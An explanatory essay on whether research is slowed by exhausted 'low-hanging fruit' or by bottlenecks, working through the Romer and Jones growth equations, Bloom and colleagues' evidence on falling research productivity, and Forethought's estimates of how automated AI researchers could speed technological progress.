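# Low-hanging fruit and bottlenecks in scientific and technological progress

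## The question and the growth equation behind it

Rich countries put far more people and money into research than they did a century ago, yet their living standards do not rise any faster. Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2017) divides American spending on research, software and similar products by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra labour and machinery cannot account for) has been flat or falling. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* describes the same mismatch across the OECD countries after the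 Second World War. US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year through the 2010s, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004 (Syverson 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*).

One explanation is that the low-hanging fruit is gone. In this debate, the term means discoveries that whoever is searching can make with little effort. Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* argued that America had already used up its share. Another explanation is bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or a step that nothing else can replace, so it limits the whole no matter how abundant everything else becomes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

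The question has become more pressing because AI systems may soon supply more research effort than any human population could. If they do, and if the added effort speeds up discovery, the result could be a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable within months or a few years. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the term for minutes, hours or days and called months or years "moderate", as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records.) Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a century of technological progress in just a few years. Whether that is plausible depends heavily on two or three numbers in an equation that economists wrote down long before anyone applied it to AI.

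### Ideas, and Romer's model

In growth theory, an idea is knowledge that any number of people can use at once, and the equation depends on this property. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Economists call goods like the program nonrival.

Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gave the example of a firm that makes hard disks. If the firm builds a second identical factory and hires a second identical workforce, it doubles its output without having to design the disk again. If it also doubles the engineering hours behind the design and gets a disk that holds 50% more, it produces three times the original storage from twice the inputs. Because people can all use the same ideas without dividing them up, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas.

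Let A be the level of technology, or stock of ideas, and L the research effort, which in the simplest case is a count of researchers. (Romer weighted them by their schooling.) Romer's equation is then

dA/dt = δ L A

where dA/dt is the amount technology gains per unit of time and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into the growth rate of technology and leaves δL on the right. Growth is proportional to the number of researchers. If a million of them produce 2% growth, two million produce 4%, and go on producing it for as long as they stay in their jobs.

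Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. In Romer's model, this ratio is the constant δ. An engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago because there is more knowledge to draw on, and Romer assumed that this advantage grows in exact proportion to that knowledge, the A on the right-hand side of the equation. Romer concedes that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result", and that whether research opportunities are petering out is an empirical question that the theory cannot settle. Romer chose the convenient form partly because recent history offered no evidence that they were.

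### Jones's correction

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the evidence was there. Had growth followed Romer's equation from, say, 1.5% in the 1930s, a 23-fold rise in research effort would have carried it to nearly 35%. Jones kept the structure of the model and loosened the two places where Romer had assumed strict proportion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the result as

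dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A, L and δ mean what they did before. The two exponents are new, and most of the dispute is about their size.

λ (lambda) is the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of people who work at the same time multiplies progress by 2^λ. At λ = 1 they never get in each other's way; at λ = 0.5, twice the researchers bring only about 1.4 times the progress, because some of them duplicate work that others are doing. Nobody agrees on the value. Bloom and colleagues take 1 as their benchmark and check their results at 0.75. They add that the effect is probably harsher when effort doubles within a year than when it builds up slowly, a caution that matters for any sudden arrival of automated researchers.

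β (beta) is the fishing-out effect, or how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. At β = 0 (with λ = 1) the equation is Romer's again. Between 0 and 1, accumulated knowledge still helps researchers to add to the stock, though by less and less in proportion to what is already there. Above 1, knowledge gets in the way: even additions of a fixed size become harder to make.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g:

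g = δ L^λ / A^β

Research effort pushes growth up and the level of technology already reached drags it down. Suppose that effort grows at a steady rate n. The numerator then grows at λn and the denominator at βg, and g can hold still only if the two rates match. Setting λn = βg gives the steady growth rate:

g = λn / β

The economy also tends towards this rate. When growth is above it, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so growth slows; when growth is below it, the reverse happens. To get the growth rate of income per person, Jones multiplies the formula by another exponent, which measures how much ideas matter to production. The example below sets this exponent to 1.

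The formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers but not the number itself. Jones concluded in 1995 that long-run growth depends on things such as population growth, which a research subsidy does not change. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. On the steady path, technology doubles r times for each doubling of research effort.

### A worked example

Jones reads the American figures as roughly consistent with β = 3 if λ = 1. If research effort also grows at 4% a year, close to the historical rate, steady growth is 4%/3, or about 1.3% a year. The returns to research are one third, so doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 26%, and doubling the level of technology takes eight times the effort. Research productivity falls by 4% a year along this path, exactly offsetting the growth in effort.

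Now change the research effort in year 0. In one case the number of researchers doubles overnight and then resumes its 4% growth. In another it stops growing for good. The yearly growth of technology runs as follows:

| Research effort | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year throughout | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Doubles once, then grows 4% a year | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
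| Fixed from year 0 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Doubling research effort at first doubles growth, as in Romer's equation. But faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and half of the gain in growth is gone within ten years. The lasting result is a level of technology 26% higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

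With a fixed number of researchers, technology never stops improving, but its growth rate falls toward zero. The first doubling takes 175 years and the second takes 1,400.

How quickly a burst fades depends mostly on β. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% back to a long-run rate of 1%. It takes 14 years at β = 3 and 203 years at β = 0.2, the value that Bloom and colleagues estimate for computer chips. In a field like that, a temporary acceleration would last longer than a human lifetime, so the distinction between a level effect and a growth effect would hardly matter in practice.

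Level effects have also been large historically. Of the 2% yearly growth in American income per person since the 1950s, Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in the model. He attributes about 0.7 points to a rising share of people in research, 0.5 to better education, and the rest to higher employment and better matching of people to jobs. Jones calls these back-of-the-envelope estimates. But if they are roughly right, most growth over the past half-century came from changes that must eventually end, because both years of schooling and the share of people in research have upper limits. Educating researchers better doesn't remove the limit, since a given amount of schooling produces only a one-time, fixed increase in a researcher's productivity.

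*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same division in a model that includes capital, where population growth drives the long-run growth rate and research intensity mainly sets levels. In this model, if existing knowledge hinders new research strongly enough, the steady path becomes unstable and innovation swings between slumps and recoveries.

### Three regimes

So far researchers have come from outside the model. To see what happens when they do not, it helps to strip the equation down to its feedback, as Ord does:

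dA/dt = k A^m

Here k is a constant and m measures how strongly the level of technology affects its own further increase. (Ord calls this exponent r, which is a different quantity from the ratio λ/β.) There are three regimes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe them as follows:

- When m is below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances, and progress fizzles out.
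- When m is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and technology grows exponentially. Economists call this a knife-edge, because the smallest change in m destroys it.
- When m is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level of technology. This is self-sustaining acceleration, progress that keeps speeding up although nobody adds anything from outside.

With a fixed number of researchers, m is 1 − β. Since β is positive, m is below 1 and progress always slows. A growing population avoids this slowdown only because it keeps adding researchers.

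But technology can itself produce researchers. Over most of human history better techniques fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord cites Michael Kremer's 1993 model of this loop, which Kremer fitted to a million years in which the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. AI could close the loop much more tightly. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computing power C, and that A measures how efficiently they use it. Twice the efficiency then means twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so that L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

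dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and m has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which is to say whenever r is greater than 1. The reasoning in doublings is shorter. One doubling of technology doubles the number of researchers, and a doubling of researchers is worth r further doublings of technology. If r is above 1, each round brings more than the last.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth still slows, but the loop makes it slow less sharply. Each doubling takes four times as long as the one before, compared with eight times as long when the number of researchers is fixed. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half years in total.

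No real process does that. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the literal infinity, and takes it as a sign that the equation must stop fitting at some earlier point. Technology might or might not advance a very long way before then. The exponents need not stay constant, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for spurts that begin and then die away. In Jones's equation, when machines take over all of the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. This rules out a common inference, made by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, that once machines could design better machines there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

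Setting L equal to C × A also assumes that research needs only automated labour, but Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, data and the computing power for experiments among the inputs that could run short. If one of these is hard to replace, a low β is not enough.

### Three positions

The first position is that untapped discoveries are plentiful but the people or machines to search for them are scarce. If so, a large increase in research effort should bring a large and lasting increase in the pace of discovery.

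According to the second position, each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an ever larger research effort. On this view, a one-time increase in the number of researchers, human or artificial, raises growth only temporarily.

On the third view, the slowest step in research determines how fast it progresses, however many ideas there are to find. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such steps weak links and argue that they limit the explosive growth that automation might otherwise bring.

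## The case that plentiful discoveries remain

Most inventions combine existing things, and even a short list of things can be combined in an enormous number of ways. The belief that discoveries are plentiful usually starts from this arithmetic. In 1993 Romer gave the example of a children's chemistry set, whose contents allow more mixtures than the universe has atoms. If each ingredient is either included or left out, n ingredients make 2^n mixtures. Ten make about a thousand, and 266 make about 10^80, which *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* compares with the number of atoms in the observable universe. Varying the proportions and the order of mixing multiplies the count further.

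Statisticians call this rapid growth in possibilities the curse of dimensionality. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) opens with a passage in which Romer describes it as "for economic purposes, a remarkable blessing". Even if only a tiny fraction of the mixtures is worth having, people will not run out of good ones.

### Ideas made from other ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a theory of growth on such counts. In its model, researchers combine pairs of existing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties, and each success becomes an idea that can be used in later combinations. For example, Edison tried thousands of materials as a light bulb filament before one worked, and the bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

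*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the process with numbers. A society with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs. Most are worthless (the essay's example is chicken ice cream), but if 1% of them work, the society gains 49 ideas. Its 149 ideas form 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, and these yield about 60 more ideas. Growth looks ordinary for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, with 1.6 million untried pairs in the fifth round and 153 million in the sixth.

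If testing a pair costs $1 million, the United States could test every pair in the fifth round for less than a tenth of its 2020 GDP. In the sixth round there are 153 million pairs, and its entire GDP of $21 trillion would pay for only 21 million tests. From then on, extra ideas make no difference, because growth depends on how many tests the economy can pay for. The economy still grows at a steady exponential rate, since successful technologies earn income, some of which pays for more research. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process new ideas into usable form than by our ability to generate them.

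If Weitzman is right, combinations never run short, and testing more of them brings more growth. But his result also supports the worry about bottlenecks, since a machine that only proposes combinations adds to a supply that already exceeds what can be tested. A backlog may be forming now. In a survey of 637 American and British researchers, part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, respondents said that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that agents raise for science funders.

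### Many combinations, few good ones

A backlog of hypotheses is useful only if some of them are right. Weitzman gets steady growth by assuming that a fixed share of combinations always works, but that share could fall, because ideas that are themselves elaborate combinations might be harder to combine. He also found that growth can halt if combining ideas gets progressively harder.

Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* drops the fixed share and gives each recipe its own quality, drawn at random. If the qualities follow a bell curve centred on zero, a searcher starting from zero needs two draws on average to find an improvement. That number rises quickly as the searcher's best recipe gets better, to about six draws at one standard deviation above the centre, about 740 at three, and about 3.5 million at five.

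How quickly the best recipe improves depends on the tail of the distribution, or how common exceptionally good recipes are. Cunningham's *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* summarises the cases from a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum. If quality has a maximum, growth dies out. If the tail is thin, as in an exponential distribution, the best of n draws improves only with the logarithm of n. If the tail is fat (a Pareto distribution, where extreme outliers are fairly common), the best draw improves as a fixed power of n. A research effort that grows by a steady percentage can therefore sustain steady growth with a fat tail, but not with a thin one.

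Jones showed that combinations can rescue the thin-tailed case. With N ingredients there are 2^N recipes, and the best of them has a quality proportional to

ln(2^N) = N ln 2

Because the logarithm undoes the exponential, quality rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If ingredients grow by 2% a year, technology does too. On these assumptions, a vast number of combinations is just enough to keep growth steady.

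Each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so if every recipe cost money to evaluate, no budget could keep up and progress would slow. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* therefore reads Jones's model as having two stages, in which researchers sort through the possibilities for free and spend money only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote from experience that sterile combinations do not even present themselves to an inventor's mind. But human minds may not be able to keep up this sorting as the possibilities multiply. The argument from abundance therefore depends on a cheap way to sort them, and its defenders now look to AI for that.

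### How AI might find the good ones

Agrawal and colleagues put the sorting into an equation. Let A again be the stock of knowledge. One researcher can draw on an amount A^φ, with φ (phi) between 0 and 1, so the share of knowledge that any one person commands shrinks as the stock grows. The combinations within that person's reach number

Z = 2^(A^φ)

and L researchers together add to knowledge at the rate

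dA/dt = k L^λ (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here k is a constant and λ is the stepping-on-toes effect. The new exponent, θ (theta), measures how well researchers turn possible combinations into discoveries. When Z is large, 1% more combinations yield roughly θ% more discoveries. As θ falls to zero, the last factor approaches the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to A^φ. The equation then becomes Jones's from 1995, with φ in place of 1 − β.

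AI can raise φ, and with it the long-run growth rate, by finding the relevant literature. It can also raise θ by predicting which combinations will work; the paper's examples include Atomwise, a company that uses deep learning to pick out promising drug molecules. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ then drifts back towards zero, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any discovery technology. Under that assumption, better prediction temporarily speeds up growth but doesn't change the long-run rate.

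Agrawal and colleagues assume that this burst fades, though, rather than deriving it from evidence. They point out that if θ settles at any positive value, however small, growth eventually speeds up without limit. They prefer the other assumption partly because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model, which is a good reason for a modeller but not evidence about the world. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* defends their choice by noting that the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses, which allow some 10^45,000 combinations, far too many for any computer to search. But that number is an obstacle only if a searcher has to look at every combination. A chemist who knows how atoms bond can rule out most arrangements of them without making any.

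The model favors the optimists' case in another respect. Income in the model grows at the same rate as A, and a positive φ means that β is below 1. The American record suggests that λ/β is about one third, so λ would have to be below one third. Forethought cites work by Jones and Williams as some evidence that λ is above one half.

Whether a searcher can skip most of the possibilities depends on how they are arranged. Cunningham imagines a landscape in which each point is a possible method of production and its height is that method's cost, which is unknown until somebody tries it. In a random landscape, the height of one point can't be used to predict the height of any other. A searcher then needs only enough intelligence to avoid trying the same method twice, so AI doesn't help. Cunningham's examples are the discovery of species, viruses and planets, and the mapping of a genome's exact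 sequence.

In a regular landscape the heights follow a hidden pattern, so every trial improves the guesses about all the other points, and a better mind makes better guesses. Protein folding and bridge design are both like this. Newton's mechanics, for example, gives the stability of any bridge, including those nobody has built. Rugged landscapes lie in between, because a point resembles its near neighbours but not distant ones. A fairly simple rule for extrapolating from the neighbours is enough in these landscapes, so extra intelligence again adds little.

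Cunningham thinks most real search is directed, because if it were random, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That seems right, but Cunningham's draft gives examples rather than a measurement of how much research is regular enough for AI to transform it. A field can also move from random to directed search. Cunningham counts plant breeding as random if breeders simply keep the highest-yielding plants from each crop, but breeders who can read the plants' genes have a pattern to work with.

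The distinction also affects where AI would be useful. If a landscape has structure, a good prediction saves the most money where each trial is expensive, as in drug development or training large AI models. Cunningham disagrees with Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis, both of Google, who he says believe that AI will help only where results are cheap to check.

### The supply of searchers

AI could also increase the number of researchers. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, argues that science has depended on talented, highly trained people, that sending more people to graduate school increases their number only up to a point, and that low fertility makes the shortage worse. If AI agents can work as autonomous researchers, the number of researchers depends instead on the number of chips and data centres. Smith adds that AI does not need the decades of training that a human scientist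 does, can absorb a whole literature quickly, and can show human scientists where the frontier of their field lies.

Smith argues that agents can avoid the stepping-on-toes effect by working on many different problems at once, even if a million of them could not solve one problem much faster than a thousand. This is a reason to expect a λ closer to 1, as long as there are enough separate problems worth working on. Smith also describes a loop in which discoveries raise GDP and higher GDP pays for more research.

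None of this shows that discoveries are plentiful. Research would slow down if either searchers or discoveries were scarce, and adding searchers would not increase the number of discoveries left to make. Smith allows that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns, and predicts a golden age only for the next few decades.

### A century in a decade

In Forethought's report on the intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that progress gets harder and that researchers duplicate each other's work, but they argue that research effort will grow fast enough to overcome both.

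They take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the value of β that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy if λ is 0.75. With research effort growing at 4% a year, steady growth is

g = λn / β = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

Over a century this multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. The calculation estimates how fast research effort would have to grow to achieve the same increase in ten years.

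In the steady state, ten times the growth requires ten times n, so effort must grow by 40% a year. But technology takes time to reach its new pace, and a decade is too short for that. To reach ten times the old pace on the first day, effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. (The factor would be only 10 if λ were 1, with no duplicated effort.) From then on, growth of 40% a year would offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries and multiply effort by another 29 over ten years. In total, effort would grow by a factor of about 620, an average of 90% a year.

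No such jump would happen on the first day, so effort that builds up gradually has to grow a little faster. Forethought estimates that it would have to grow by around 100% a year, doubling every year for a decade. Solving the equation for perfectly smooth growth gives a figure nearer 120%, but the difference is small compared with the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

They expect this because of trends in AI. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its GPT-3.5 model. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of running AI at a given level of ability improves about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running it grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of AI researchers of fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year, compared with 4% a year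 for human researchers.

Forethought does not assume that this continues. Its conservative scenario covers the ten years after AI's total research effort catches up with that of humans. By then, a lack of electric power has stopped training runs from growing. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing power for running them doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the model, this produces as much progress in the decade as roughly three centuries would at the old rate. In the aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

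So far the calculation treats research as pure thought. A footnote adds physical inputs such as laboratory workers and equipment. Wages make up about 70% of American spending on research and development, so Forethought writes research effort as

L = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is cognitive labour and P is everything physical. If P does not grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be 3.7 times larger, and its later growth has to rise from 40% to about 57% a year. Over the decade that makes a factor of about 7,400 instead of 620. The conservative scenario still clears it more than a thousand times over.

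This form of the equation, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, sets the elasticity of substitution between thought and physical inputs at 1. Enough extra thinking can then make up for any shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to find this plausible. With cheap cognitive labour, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could reuse old data, and in fields like materials science they could often run simulations instead. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth of advances even if particle physics stood still. Forethought cautions in a footnote that a field that improves very quickly can shrink as a share of the economy, so its gains count for less in measured productivity. If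 the elasticity is below 1, extra thinking eventually stops helping.

There is a more basic difficulty in the same footnotes, and Forethought credits the economist Phil Trammell with it. Perhaps the work that researchers can do in parallel runs out, and further progress has to wait for experiments that must follow one after another. Forethought represents this by letting growth rise with the logarithm of effort:

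g = c ln L

where c is a constant. The authors choose the units so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as with λ = 0.75, and leave out the fishing-out effect entirely. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still more than ten times faster, but only just, and Forethought concedes that the case is no longer clear once discoveries also get harder to make.

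Data could hardly distinguish the two equations near today's level of effort. Their predictions diverge over a ten-million-fold increase, but American research effort has grown only 23-fold since the 1930s. The forecast of a century in a decade therefore relies on a pattern holding far outside the range in which anyone has observed it. The enormous margin in the conservative scenario protects the forecast against errors in λ or β, but not against the curve having a different shape.

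### How far away the ceilings are

Research effort can only grow this much if AI itself can still improve a great deal. Forethought estimates that the largest training runs can grow by roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power, and possibly on chips and data. Much of the remaining improvement would have to come from better software. In the decade after AI catches up with human researchers, algorithms would have to become 10,000 times more efficient in the conservative scenario and ten million times more efficient in the aggressive one.

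The usual benchmark for learning efficiency is the human brain. According to Forethought, language models on some measures take very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a brain uses by adulthood. If the brain's efficiency were the limit for AI software, the conservative scenario would just about fit within it, provided that most of the gap remained at the start of the decade. The aggressive scenario would require software that learns far more efficiently than people do.

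In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much further software could improve. For gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain, Davidson interviewed people about how efficiency might improve, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for fundamental improvements that nobody had listed, after a reviewer suggested there could be some. Davidson calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts as fair the criticism that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations. The critics wanted more weight on the possibility that the limit is very far away, but estimates this speculative could as easily be too high as too low.

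Progress may stop before it reaches the ceiling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* separates improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, each with its own eventual limit, and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches any of them. The distance to the ceiling indicates how much remains to be found, but not how much effort each step takes.

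Some parts of AI software also have limits that are close and easy to calculate. A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Larger gains require a different algorithm that needs fewer multiplications. Cunningham gives an example from communications, where the codes that protect messages against noise are already very close to the limit set by Claude Shannon's theory. Data compression, by contrast, has kept improving, and language models have recently made it far more efficient.

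Progress in algorithms in general is just as uneven. Cunningham cites a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson, who found virtually no progress in nearly half of the algorithm families they examined. In 14% of the families, the improvements from better algorithms were orders of magnitude larger than those from better hardware.

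## The case that discoveries grow harder to make

A field can have plenty left to discover and still need more researchers every decade to keep up its pace. The best-known attempt to measure this increase is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. They found that research productivity had fallen in the American economy as a whole and in almost every narrower field they examined.

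### How to count ideas and researchers

Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. A constant flow of ideas therefore means constant exponential growth. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If a plant-breeding team of fixed size adds two bushels per acre every year, its research productivity falls by their measure, because two bushels are a shrinking percentage of the yield.

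Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages because adjusting only for consumer prices would overstate the growth in research effort. Suppose a laboratory employs the same 100 people for 35 years while real wages double. Its budget, adjusted for consumer prices, also doubles, so research effort would seem to have doubled. Research productivity would then seem to fall even in an economy that followed Romer's equation exactly. Dividing by the wage keeps measured effort at 100 people. It also allows for differences in talent, since less able recruits earn less and so add less to the count.

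Bloom and colleagues measure the wage as the average income of men with at least four years of college. That average may rise too slowly, because the typical graduate may become less able as more people go to college. Research effort would then seem to grow faster than it did. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculations with wages growing one percentage point faster each year. Research productivity for the whole economy then fell by 4.1% a year, instead of just over 5%. When they used GDP per person in place of the wage, it fell by 4.4% a year.

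### The American economy

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, American research productivity, measured as productivity growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41. Effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8 (41/23), so the rise in effort accounts for most of the fall.

A fall of just over 5% a year halves research productivity about every 13 years. The United States would therefore have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. Effort grew by 4.3% a year, which doubles it only every 16 years, and growth slowed. However, research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when computers and the internet lifted growth.

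American spending may be too narrow a measure, because American firms also use ideas from abroad. The appendix shows that research productivity falls by about as much or more when measured with broader counts, such as the number of researchers in the OECD countries, which rose 3.4-fold after 1981.

National totals have a more serious problem. *Growth Without Scale Effects* and several other papers of the late 1990s pointed out that a larger economy makes more kinds of products. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Research productivity would appear to have halved, although no team had become less productive. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single products, where this cannot happen.

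### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure the research effort behind it, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM that also did other research, they used patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors.

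Research effort rose 18-fold over the period, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at the same pace. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had stayed constant, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast by 2014, with the number of transistors doubling every six weeks.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted. Across the other industry-wide measures, it ranges from 8 to 26. For Intel alone it is 347, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research.

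A fall of 6.8% a year sounds worse than the 5% for the whole economy. But chips improved far more in that time. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years is about 21 doublings, a more than two-million-fold increase. Spread over those doublings, an 18-fold rise in effort means that each one took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. The fishing-out effect β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology:

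β = 6.8% / 35% ≈ 0.2

The same calculation for the whole economy gives about 5% / 1.5%, or a little over 3. Among the fields for which Bloom and colleagues report this ratio, chips have the mildest diminishing returns, apart from one measure of cotton research. Research productivity for chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly, which they suggest happened because so many other industries wanted better chips.

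### Crops, medicine and firms

Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. They grew by about 1.5% a year, and that rate showed no upward trend. Meanwhile, research effort to improve corn and soybean seed rose 23-fold. The cotton results are less clear. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is counted with seed research, effort on cotton rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity rose by 1.3% a year.

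Medicine needs a different measure because life expectancy doesn't grow exponentially. In the United States, it has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure output as the years of life saved per 1,000 people by lower death rates from a disease, and effort as the number of publications or clinical trials on that disease. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that had fallen to just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 to less than one.

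Before 1985, though, research productivity on both measures of cancer was rising. Bloom and colleagues infer that in some fields ideas may become easier to find before they become harder. This pattern is hard to fit with any equation that has a fixed β.

Finally, Bloom and colleagues looked at publicly traded firms that report research spending, using growth in sales, stock market value, employment and sales per worker as signs of new ideas. Averaged over these measures, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, so a firm needed 15 times as many researchers to grow as fast as it had 30 years earlier. Sales can rise or fall for many reasons besides research. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but the fall in research productivity remains large when they put those firms back in. Between 12% and 22% of firms, depending on the sample, became more productive at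 research.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 5.1% | about 3 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 9.9% | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3% | 6.3 |
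| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 3.4% | 2.5 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cancer survival (trials) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | 5.1% | – |
| Heart disease deaths (trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 7.2% | – |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 11.1% | 1.1 |

Economists disagree about what these falls measure and what caused them. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), for example, reports that research in American manufacturing has become more effective at raising productivity since 1976.

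### New drugs

The pharmaceutical industry has an even longer record of decline. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall up to 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. Over the same period, the tools of drug research became much cheaper. The cost of sequencing DNA, for instance, fell even faster than the cost of computing.

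Bloom and colleagues find a much smaller fall than Scannell does. They estimate that research productivity in drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it fivefold lower in 2014 than in 1970. They start 20 years later than Scannell, and they divide spending by wages, which rise faster than prices.

In 2012, Scannell and colleagues proposed the "better than the Beatles" problem as one cause of falling productivity in drug research. A new pop song would be hard to sell if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them. Drug companies face a similar problem because old medicines lose their patents and become cheap but still work. A new treatment for high blood pressure, for example, has to improve on decades of good ones. Scannell and colleagues distinguished this from a shortage of low-hanging fruit. There may be many drugs still to find, but existing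 drugs make most of them less valuable.

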